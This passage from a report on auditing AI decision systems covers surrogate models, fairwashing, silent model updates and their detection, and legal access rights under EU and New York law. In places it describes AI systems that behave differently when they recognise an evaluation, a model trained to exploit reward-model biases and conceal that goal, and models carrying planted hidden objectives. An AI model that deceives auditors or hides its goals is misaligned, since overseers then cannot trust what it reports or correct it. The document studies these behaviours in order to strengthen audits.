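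A surrogate built from the official emissions tests would have accurately modelled a clean car. Similarly, if a lender applies one decision policy to auditors and another to customers, the auditor's surrogate will copy the one for auditors, and more queries through the same channel will only make that copy more accurate. As with answers altered to stop distillers, her fidelity check won't reveal the problem, because the test queries get the same treatment. Nobody has to program the difference, since recent language models show signs of recognising evaluations.

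### Explanations that fit a single decision

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) studies a service that gives everyone its real decisions but lies about the reasons. It compares the service to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but gives another reason.

A visitor can't expose the lie on her own. She can check that the stated reason is true of her and fits the decision, but not that the bouncer applies it to anyone else. Whatever the decision, some lawful rule, meaning one that ignores the forbidden feature, would also have produced it. If the decision is yes or no, half of all lawful rules would have, because every rule that admits her has an exact opposite that refuses her.

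Comparing two visitors may expose a false explanation. Suppose a club turns away anyone in disguise who is 60 or over, and tells them that the disguise was the reason. If a 62-year-old is refused and a 49-year-old in the same disguise gets in, the explanation was false. Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs that match on every permitted feature but get different decisions an *incoherent pair*. The Student Borrower Protection Center made this kind of comparison with its NYU and Howard applicants.

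To see how many pairs an auditor might need, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, age, foreign status, and sex together with marital status. They then replaced customers' forbidden features with those of other real customers. Swapping all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, but swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

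If a share q of pairs is incoherent, the auditor misses them all in n random pairs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one, she needs

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − q)

or 106 pairs for all four features and about 1,700 for sex and marital status. (The paper's own figures, 160 and 2,555, correspond to 99.9% confidence.) Setting one forbidden feature to a random value worked better, changing the decision in 8.09% of cases, but a service could more easily spot such profiles as artificial.

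The false reasons would not affect a surrogate fitted to the decisions. If the auditor varied age in her queries, the surrogate would show that age matters, whatever the service said about disguises.

### What a flexible model can hide

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the company answers honestly during the audit but may replace its model afterwards, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. Yan and Zhang designed their version-space guarantee for this situation.

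Suppose the company's family of models is so flexible that it can produce any pattern of decisions. The demographic parity gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Godinot and colleagues prove that after the audit the range of gaps still possible is

2 − (share of group A queried) − (share of group B queried)

Only the number of applicants queried in each group matters. With such a flexible family, the auditor can't use the answer about one applicant to predict the answer about another, so no method of choosing applicants within a group can beat picking them at random.

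Suppose an auditor queries 90 of the 300 applicants in group A and 210 of the 700 in group B. She has covered 30% of each group, but the range of possible differences between their acceptance rates is still 1.4 wide. She could reduce that width to 1 by using all 300 queries on group A.

Few models are that flexible, so Godinot and colleagues also analyse a toy model that stores the decisions for a limited number of applicants and refuses everyone else. If it can store only 10 decisions, all approvals, the gap can be at most 10/300 in one direction and 10/700 in the other, a range of 0.048 before the auditor sends any queries. If it can store 500 and refuses all 300 applicants she queries in the example above, the range is 1.4 again. A model that can memorise half the applicants can therefore be as hard to audit as one that can memorise them all.

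They then tested real model types with random audits covering 10% of each dataset. On the COMPAS records and census income data, linear models left little room for change after the audit. Some models built from decision trees left almost the full range open on the income data. On a dataset of only 395 school pupils, even linear models could be hard to audit. Whatever the model, a random sample still measures the gap at the time of the audit.

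Queries can also miss manipulation that happened before the audit. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), query access does not reveal that a developer has edited a model's parameters by hand, though the training code and data would. If the developer instead chose a convenient model from many candidates, even retraining it from the same code and data would not expose the choice. The paper proposes that developers register their selection procedure in advance.

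### Checking the audit API against the product

Some audits run through a special API that the audited company provides. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that an auditor who relies on this API alone cannot detect false answers that pass her fairness test. Repeating queries, as the robust version of ALeBi does, doesn't help if the API returns the same false answer each time. She needs a second source that the company doesn't control or can't tailor to her, such as the product that ordinary users see. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant differences between TikTok's official API and its public interface.

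If the two sources should match exactly, a single mismatch is enough to justify suspicion. But they often take different inputs. A hiring API might have a field for gender, while the product accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from the first name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used a rule that was right for 94.2% of people in their test. At that accuracy, 127 comparisons with an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches on average, and the auditor should become suspicious only if there are more than 12.

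The paper tests this on a simulated company whose real model gave women a favourable result only 24% as often as men. The simulated API falsified 32% of the answers that counted against it, enough to look fair. With 127 comparisons in a total budget of 750 queries, the auditor detected the falsification 70% of the time. The 70% figure may be too low, because the paper's formula predicts about 43 mismatches at that rate of falsification.

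With around 340 comparisons, she caught the company lying every time, but the margin of error on her fairness figure rose to 57%, so she would have little idea how unfair the system was. Each comparison seems to take one query to the API and one to the product, which would leave only about 70 queries for measuring fairness.

The method fails if the company can recognise the auditor when she uses the product. She also has to estimate the accuracy of her name rule from independent data, such as a census. If she used the company's estimate, the company could blame its false answers on the rule. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes a different second source, a set of cases with known correct answers that the auditor keeps secret from the company.

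The easiest precaution for an auditor with a surrogate is to build it from the API's answers and test it on the product's. At the rate at which Wang and colleagues queried chat products, 300 test queries take six hours. A poor match shows that the surrogate doesn't describe what users get, but it doesn't prove deception. Wang and colleagues found large differences between APIs and chat products but no sign that the companies were trying to fool anyone.

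### When the model changes without notice

An honest company can also invalidate a surrogate by updating its model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* mentions a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) measured how quickly an audit of language models goes out of date. He had models decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while varying only the founder's name and university. He repeated the audit over 13 months, using 248,400 queries. A year later, the providers had retired two of the four models he tested in September 2025 and withdrawn a third from the channel he used. The fourth still had the same name, but the extra money it gave founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

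A year later, a surrogate fitted to that model in 2025 would still have predicted correctly that elite founders get more, but it would have overstated the difference by about a quarter. All the models Facchini tested favoured elite founders, so the direction of a bias may stay the same when a model is replaced, even if its size changes. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and they missed their own deadline in both cases Facchini could check.

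Version names only partly help an auditor tell whether a system has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through APIs. All nine had dated or numbered versions, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering her queries was the one the company had evaluated for safety. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model. Even when the model version stays fixed, a company can change the hidden instructions or filters around it.

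#### Testing for a change

An auditor can test for changes herself. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compare two samples of answers to the same prompts, one from the API and one from a reference, such as the published weights or the same API at an earlier date. They count how often two answers have the same token in the same position, and calculate

difference = (matches within sample 1) + (matches within sample 2) − 2 × (matches between samples)

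If answers from the same source match in 30% of positions on average and answers from different sources match in 20%, the difference is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. The difference should be close to zero if the sources are identical. Shuffling the answers between the samples shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the published weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the official model. An auditor who buys access through a reseller may therefore copy the wrong model.

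Later tests reduce the cost or look for subtler changes:

- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt, and its prompts resemble ordinary traffic, but the auditor must have her own copy of the reference model.
- Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models have different favourites, so the pattern of picks identifies them.
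- *API-TAIL* (2026) is meant for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. It counts answers that would be very surprising from the advertised model, after adjusting for differences in settings. This also requires a copy of the model.
- Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to its minimum, the model still alternates between them, but a tiny change in its weights breaks the tie and one of the words disappears.

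| Test | Queries per check | Preparation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | 250 reference answers | Median of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | 5,000 reference answers | Over 99.5% correct verdicts for each of four models studied closely |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | A copy of the model | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of requests diverted |
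| Chauvin and colleagues | 15 | Usually under 1,500 queries to find tied prompts, then 250 reference answers | A changed model scored higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time |

The detection rates aren't directly comparable, because the tests looked for different changes. Diverting a tenth of the requests to a substitute model is much harder to detect than replacing the whole model. In the API-TAIL experiments, adapted versions of the 2024 and 2025 tests never detected this diversion with 200 requests once the researchers had allowed for legitimate differences in settings. API-TAIL also missed it in one case, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was an earlier release of the same model.

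Chauvin and colleagues' test needs few enough queries to run constantly. It sends five tied prompts three times each, so a daily check takes 5,475 queries a year. Three answers to an evenly tied prompt match by chance a quarter of the time, but this would happen on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. The team monitored 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

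None of these tests shows whether the decisions an auditor cares about have changed. Miao and colleagues found that a different setting can trigger an alarm even when the model is the same. A model could also pick the same favourite colours while judging job applicants differently. After an alarm, the auditor can send 300 new applications and check whether her surrogate still predicts the answers. If it doesn't, she has to collect new data.

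Measuring how much a bias has changed takes far more queries. Suppose a hiring tool's gap between men and women falls from 8 percentage points to 6.4, the same proportional drop as in Facchini's study. If interview rates are near 50% and the auditor draws new applicants each time, each of the two audits needs about 15,000 applicants from each group to reduce the margin of error on the change to 1.6 points, the size of the change itself.

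## What European and American law lets auditors query

An auditor who needs 30,000 answers can get them only if the company or the law lets her. The most important laws here are the EU's AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers large online platforms, and New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools. None of them guarantees a minimum number of queries or sets a maximum, and none requires a company to keep the same version of its system running until the audit is over.

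| Rule | Who gets access | What they can get | Can the company's terms forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, public data | Researchers who meet set criteria | Data anyone can already see, such as public posts | No |
| DSA, vetted researchers | Researchers approved by a national regulator | A platform's internal data | No, but the company can ask the regulator to change the request |
| DSA, yearly audits | An independent firm hired by the platform | Data, premises and answers to questions | No |
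| AI Act, general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and experts appointed for it | Anything from an API to the weights | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly national authorities | Documents, training data and, as a last resort, source code | No |
| Local Law 144 | An independent auditor working with the employer or vendor | Records of past applicants | Yes, because the law gives the auditor no right of access |

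These rules don't help a consumer group that wants to test a lender, as the Student Borrower Protection Center did. The group still has to use the lender's public tool on the lender's terms.

### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's access rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes the two routes that Article 40 gives researchers. Those who study risks to society can ask a platform directly for public data, for example through an API for public posts. For internal data, they need approval from a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA.

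The second route opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. According to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025), it covers data on how a platform's systems work, including its recommendations and algorithms. In *Time to Deliver*, Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025) welcomed the end of access that depended on a platform's goodwill or on personal relationships.

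Both routes give auditors data but no right to send inputs to the system. If a researcher suspects that a platform shows an advert for engineering jobs to fewer women than men, she can ask for records of who saw the advert and fit a surrogate model to them. But Article 40 doesn't oblige the platform to run its system on an invented user who differs from a real one only in sex.

A researcher requesting data under the EU's Digital Services Act may be better off than the analysts of COMPAS, who lacked most of the tool's inputs. Platforms and regulators have to publish information that helps researchers work out what to request (van de Kerkhof, 2025, *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*). However, a platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The inputs to a ranking model are probably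 among the data a platform would most want to protect.

Enforcement has so far centred on public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers' access. X's terms had forbidden eligible researchers to collect public data automatically, so the decision shows that a platform can't use its terms to override Article 40. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok put researchers through burdensome procedures and often left them with partial or unreliable data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) also reports that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder research.

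Under Article 37, each of these platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditors can demand data, enter premises and question staff. They check whether the platform meets its duties under the DSA, such as assessing and reducing risks, and they can do much of this without modelling the recommendation system's decisions.

The European Commission can go further and order a platform to open and explain its databases and algorithms, and it can appoint outside experts to help. In January 2025 it requested access to some of X's commercial APIs and told X to keep internal documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of the year. An auditor with a dated record of such changes can tell which version of the system produced each answer, even though the platform can still change the system under such an order.

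### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The AI Act comes closer to giving an auditor a right to query. Article 92, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude when the provider's documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies with the Act, or when the Office wants to investigate EU-wide risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access through an API or other means, including source code. The Office's full enforcement role began on 2 August 2026, a date that later amendments didn't change, according to ComplexDiscovery.

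The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, sets out the detailed rules. Access can extend to the model's weights, the computers that host it, and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also specify a minimum speed, which affects how long an audit takes. The 43,800-query measurement of a gap in approval rates would take over 36 days at the pace Wang and colleagues kept to on chat products, but 73 minutes through an interface that answers ten queries a second.

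Providers must also remove "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The wording seems broad enough to cover rate limits, account bans and answers altered to hinder distillation.

Another provision lets the Commission make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's access. A provider that can't see the queries will find it harder to work out what the evaluators are looking for. But it would still know which channel they were using and could connect a better-behaved model to it. The evaluators should therefore also test the ordinary product.

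The regulation doesn't mention keeping the model version fixed. The Commission's request has to state the conditions of access, which could perhaps include a fixed version. Evaluators who have the weights can also check whether the model has changed.

Outside experts need an appointment from the Commission, which has to consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, because developers often hire them to test models before release.

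#### Finished products

Article 92 covers models but not the products built on them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, also gives the AI Office authority over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office would therefore supervise a hiring assistant that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, while a national authority would supervise one that a start-up built on OpenAI's model. There are exceptions, including systems that financial institutions provide, which stay with those institutions' existing supervisors.

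For the products it supervises, the Office can order access and explanations, appoint outside auditors, and require the company to keep data and documents. A company that refuses an investigation risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

#### Evaluators under the Code of Practice

Some outside evaluators can get access without a Commission appointment. Developers can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the Act's duties. Its safety chapter applies to the models that pose the greatest risks. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They also agree to give a suitable number of evaluators free access, after release, to the model's most capable version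 and to one with the fewest safeguards.

Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. This should protect those evaluators from the account bans that an audit can provoke. But each developer decides who qualifies, and the Code covers large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, so someone studying bias in hiring may not qualify. The Omnibus notes that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and that signing one doesn't create a presumption that the developer complies with the Act.

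### High-risk systems and the postponed duties

The AI Act classes most software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or predicts reoffending as high-risk. Article 74 of the Act gives the responsible authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient.

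Authorities also have the general powers of EU product inspectors, which include acquiring samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineering them. Article 74 lets them do this remotely. For an online hiring tool, a sample would presumably be an ordinary customer account, which would give an authority the same answers as any employer, even if the company treats known auditors differently. "Reverse-engineer" might also cover building a surrogate, although that reading is untested.

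Authorities have little to enforce with these powers yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. An authority can't find that a hiring tool breaches them before 2 December 2027.

A tool already on the market in December 2027 will remain exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The tests for silent updates could alert an authority to a change, but different answers don't prove that the change was significant or that it was a change of design.

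Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents about a high-risk system through the market surveillance authority. If the documents don't show whether discrimination has occurred, Article 77 of the EU AI Act lets them ask that authority to organise tests of the system. This may become the Act's most direct way to measure a gap between men and women in a hiring tool's decisions.

### New York's audits without queries

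New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor audits it every year. The auditor doesn't have to send the tool any queries, so the audit can miss some of the tool's behavior. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the required calculation. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor divides the share of applicants the tool selects by the share in the most-selected group. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the *impact ratio* for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule.

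If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide the disparity that matters to applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. The employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, of whom 140 are men and 60 are women. At that cut-off, women's impact ratio is 6%/14% = 0.43, but the audit doesn't have to report it.

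The auditor can pool historical records from several employers. If there are still too few, she may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. She may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a file of 1,000 applicants, the smallest group she must include would have 20 people, and the margin of error on a selection rate near 50% for that group would be about 22 percentage points.

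Nobody has to act on the results under this law, whatever the ratio, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

#### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear. One audit used test data in which applicants' scores came from a random-number function, so its results couldn't show anything about how the tool treats people.

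Just over half of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Many more ratios could be that low, because 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If x applicants have no recorded group, and all of them might belong to group a, the selection rate for that group lies in the range

selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

In the example above, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 27% (40/150) if none of them were selected to 60% (90/150) if all of them were. With the men's rate still at 50%, women's impact ratio could be as low as 0.53. Using this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the applicants with missing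 data had the same mix of groups as the others.

Audits of the same tool were also hard to compare over time. For 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, the team found a successor from 2024, but without version numbers they often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Some reports from different employers contained identical results, so a rejected applicant who reads one can't tell how much of it describes the employer that rejected her. Audits of tools from the vendor HireVue posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seemed to share some of the same underlying analysis.

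#### Compliance

Gerchick and colleagues found published audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry report estimates that more than 98% of them use applicant-tracking software. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found only 13 distinct audit reports. It pointed out that a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because employers have wide discretion over whether their software falls under the law.

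In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among the same 32 companies where city officials had found one problem, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a city agency with more money and staff and a more aggressive approach under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

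Better enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce more audits, but it wouldn't give outsiders the right to query a system, for example by submitting two applications that differ only in the name. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't give outsiders the right to query advanced AI models either. It requires the largest developers to report how far outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to give any evaluator access.

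### What a surrogate is worth as evidence

An auditor may want to use a system's answers in court. In *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) distinguish two kinds of audit, mainly with French law in mind. In a "Bobby" audit, named after the British police constable, the auditor checks a precise rule directly on the system. If a travel site claims to list flights from cheapest to most expensive, the auditor searches for flights and looks for one listed above a cheaper one. A single example disproves the claim, and anyone can repeat the search by hand.

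In a "Sherlock" audit, the auditor has a broader question, such as whether a site favours a business partner. She uses many searches to build a surrogate, a copy of the site's system, and analyses that. Le Merrer and colleagues warn that every statement based on the surrogate is an assumption about the real system, because the auditor can't guarantee that the copy is correct. When they wrote, no court had ruled on the value of such evidence. They thought it might become as strong as DNA in a paternity case or remain secondary, like DNA in a criminal trial, where it can't establish guilt alone.

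Evidence from a surrogate is weaker but can be legally safer to collect, because the auditor can invent her inputs. A Bobby audit, as Le Merrer and colleagues define it, uses existing data, which may include real people's CVs that are protected by privacy law. In practice the two approaches overlap. The Student Borrower Protection Center, for example, tested Upstart directly but used an invented applicant.

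How the auditor got her answers also affects whether a French court will consider them. In December 2023 France's highest civil court confirmed that judges need not automatically exclude evidence obtained illegally or unfairly. If the auditor broke the law or the site's terms, the judge asks whether this was necessary to prove her case and proportionate to what was at stake. Her position is weaker if a less intrusive method would have proved the same point, so sending 100,000 automated queries when 1,000 would do could harm her case as well as waste money. A regulator with legal powers of access avoids most of these risks.

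#### Confirming a finding on the real system

Le Merrer and colleagues list a check against the real system as a typical step in a Sherlock audit. Suppose an auditor spends 1,000 queries on building a surrogate of a hiring tool. She then runs thousands of invented applicants through the surrogate, which uses no further queries, and finds 40 whose result changes when she changes only their sex. She submits both versions of each to the real tool, which takes 80 queries. If the real tool's decision also changes for 20 of them, she has 20 direct examples of unequal treatment, and the company can't dismiss them by questioning the accuracy of her surrogate.

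Finding 20 such examples by random search could take about 7,400 pairs, or 14,800 queries, compared with 1,080 here. That estimate uses the 0.27% rate that Le Merrer and Trédan found when they swapped bank customers' sex and marital status. The reduction depends on the surrogate being good enough to find such rare cases.

The 20 confirmed examples show that the tool sometimes decides by sex, but not how often, because the surrogate selected the applicants most likely to reveal this. An auditor still needs a random sample to estimate the rate.

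The auditor should confirm her findings before the company changes the system. In proceedings over a general-purpose model, the European Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings, and it can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct. By then the provider may have retired the model. Within a year, providers had retired two of the four models that Facchini tested. Nobody can check conclusions drawn from a surrogate against a retired model unless the provider kept a copy.

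## Proposals for the access auditors should have

Casper and colleagues hold that queries are useful but can't support a rigorous audit on their own. Cen and Alur want the law to guarantee auditors at least the right to query, and they accept that some audits need more. The two groups differ mainly over what access an auditor should get by default.

### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues make their case in roughly these steps:

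1. An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can send, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. She can easily miss rare failures, such as a *backdoor*, where a hidden trigger changes how the system behaves.
2. She can't test the parts of the system separately, for example the model without its filters.
3. Her results depend on which queries she chose, and a developer who knows them can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.
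4. She can't reliably explain a decision from outputs alone, and the reasons a language model gives for its decisions often don't match how it reached them.
5. With the internals, she could use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, study what parts of the model represent, and train the model further to bring out abilities that the developer suppressed.

They conclude that close scrutiny requires white-box access, along with the training data and documents.

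The best reason for an auditor of a decision policy to want more than query access is that queries can miss rare failures. When Claude audited radiotherapy networks with at most 150 queries, it found only one of three hidden exceptions. But access to the weights doesn't guarantee success either, because no known method can efficiently decide in all cases whether two networks are equivalent, even with both sets of weights.

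The other limits matter less if the auditor only wants to know what the system decides. A loan applicant receives the combined result of the model and any filters, so it usually makes sense to test them together. An auditor can also measure a gap in approval rates without explaining it.

White-box access can provide better evidence that a model ignores something. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only compare answers and report that she found no difference. If she can see the model's internal activity, she can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from it. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. The test is less useful if the classifier succeeds, because a model may register a user's politics, or an applicant's sex, without acting on it.

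An auditor who can't access a system's internals can sometimes use a surrogate instead. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running white-box methods on an openly available model and trying the results on the closed models. An auditor could similarly search her surrogate for troubling cases, then check them on the real system.

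### The case for queries as a minimum

Cen and Alur first consider what counts as evidence about the system that makes the decisions. An auditor could ask for the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, or the trained model. The same data, procedure or design can produce models that behave quite differently, so only the trained model shows how the deployed system will behave.

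Querying is the weakest form of access to a trained model, so Cen and Alur expect it to expose the fewest secrets. An auditor can also send the same queries to any kind of model and test situations that haven't arisen yet. Cen and Alur compare querying to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component. They want auditors to have at least this black-box access, and more where the audit question requires it. They doubt that an auditor needs more for the selection rates in New York's hiring law.

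Cen and Alur go too far in two of their claims. Queries can reveal a lot about a simple model. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, copied two-class logistic regressions with an average of 41 scored queries. Cen and Alur also write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. They are contrasting AI systems with human recruiters, who can behave better while an auditor is watching. But a company can give auditors access to a better-behaved model, and even an honest company's API may give different answers from its product.

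Cen and Alur accept that queries reveal little about a developer's choices. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. An auditor who had seen the weighting could have questioned it early, but one limited to queries would have had to infer it from what appeared in people's feeds.

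Casper and colleagues worry that regulators will settle for black-box audits and that weak audits will create false trust. Cen and Alur worry about access that exposes trade secrets and requires a custom method for every system. For a regulator checking hundreds of hiring tools, a standard set of queries is more practical. Casper and colleagues' argument is stronger for the few most capable language models, where a rare failure could do serious harm.

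### Searching for a hidden objective

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues (2025) gave auditors different access to the same model. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the *reward model*, which scores the language model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then looked for it using behavioural tests, tools for examining the model's internals, and analysis of the training data. Several teams found it, relying heavily on samples of the training data, but the one team without the data did not.

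One failure is weak evidence that the data mattered. Suppose three teams had the data and succeeded, and a fourth had none and failed. The fourth team may have been less skilled or less lucky. If the data made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without data. With 19 successful teams, that chance would still be one in 20. A modest extension to eight teams would be far more convincing. If the four with the data all succeeded and the four without it all failed, the equivalent chance would be one in 70.

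The result is still plausible, because training data can contain direct traces of what a developer taught a model. It supports giving auditors training data more than giving them weights.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tests access to the internals more directly. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two language models: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They broke the models' internal activity into features and ranked the features by how much more active they were on text that showed the objective than on ordinary text. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs.

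However, the method started from transcripts in which the models were already pursuing the objective, so an auditor could have noticed the dessert adverts by reading those transcripts. The test would be harder without them. Access to the weights also made little difference in the stroke-model audits.

### Access between the two

Under *structured access*, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls what each outsider can do with it. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on published research and interviews with AI researchers to identify the access they needed. It recommends a research API that shows the scores the model uses to choose each word, identifies which model is answering, and keeps old versions available after a new release. Trusted researchers could also fine-tune the model, but the API would not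 let them inspect its weights.

Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) reports that many of the researchers' evaluations needed only queries, though a doctoral student complained that the cost mounts when results must be statistically significant. It also recommends stable, clearly labelled model versions and an independently mediated programme for granting access.

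Casper and colleagues describe ways to give an auditor more access without handing over the weights. The auditor could develop her tests on a mock model, and the developer would then run them on the real one. Or she could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. There, computing time would be the main limit on her queries, and she would have little need for a surrogate.

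A *safe harbour* protects access that a researcher already has. The company promises not to sue or ban people who test its system in good faith and follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed this for AI. It would help an auditor whose thousands of similar queries look like distillation, and it could let her train a surrogate if the company also waived its ban on training. It wouldn't give her scores or a fixed version of the system.

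Charnock and colleagues grade access in three levels:

- **Level 1** allows black-box queries, including to versions without safety training, and shows the model's written reasoning.
- **Level 2** adds the probabilities of output tokens, control over sampling, and fine-tuning.
- **Level 3** adds full access to the internals and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

Levels 1 and 2 give evaluators at least 20 business days, and level 3 gives them longer. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer level 2 now. Level 2 would be a large improvement for an auditor building a surrogate of a language model's choices, because a single query can return a probability that she would otherwise need about 385 repeats to estimate to within 5 percentage points.

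*Frontier AI Auditing* instead defines four levels of confidence in an audit's conclusions. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on the company's own statements. The second level takes months and includes a check that the audited model is the one the company has deployed. The third requires white-box access over several years, and the fourth is meant to catch deliberate deception.

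| Proposal | Number of queries | Scores | Training a surrogate | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research API (Bucknall and Trager) | Extensive, but possibly expensive | Yes | Not settled | Yes |
| Secure room (Casper and colleagues) | Limited mainly by computing time | Yes | Little need for one | Not settled |
| Safe harbour (Longpre and colleagues) | Whatever the service already allows | Only if the service shows them | Only if the promise covers it | No |
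| Level 1 (Charnock and colleagues) | Not settled | No | Not settled | Recommended, but not part of the level |
| Level 2 (Charnock and colleagues) | Not settled | Yes | Not settled | Recommended, but not part of the level |
| Lowest level (*Frontier AI Auditing*) | Not settled | Yes | Not settled | Not settled |

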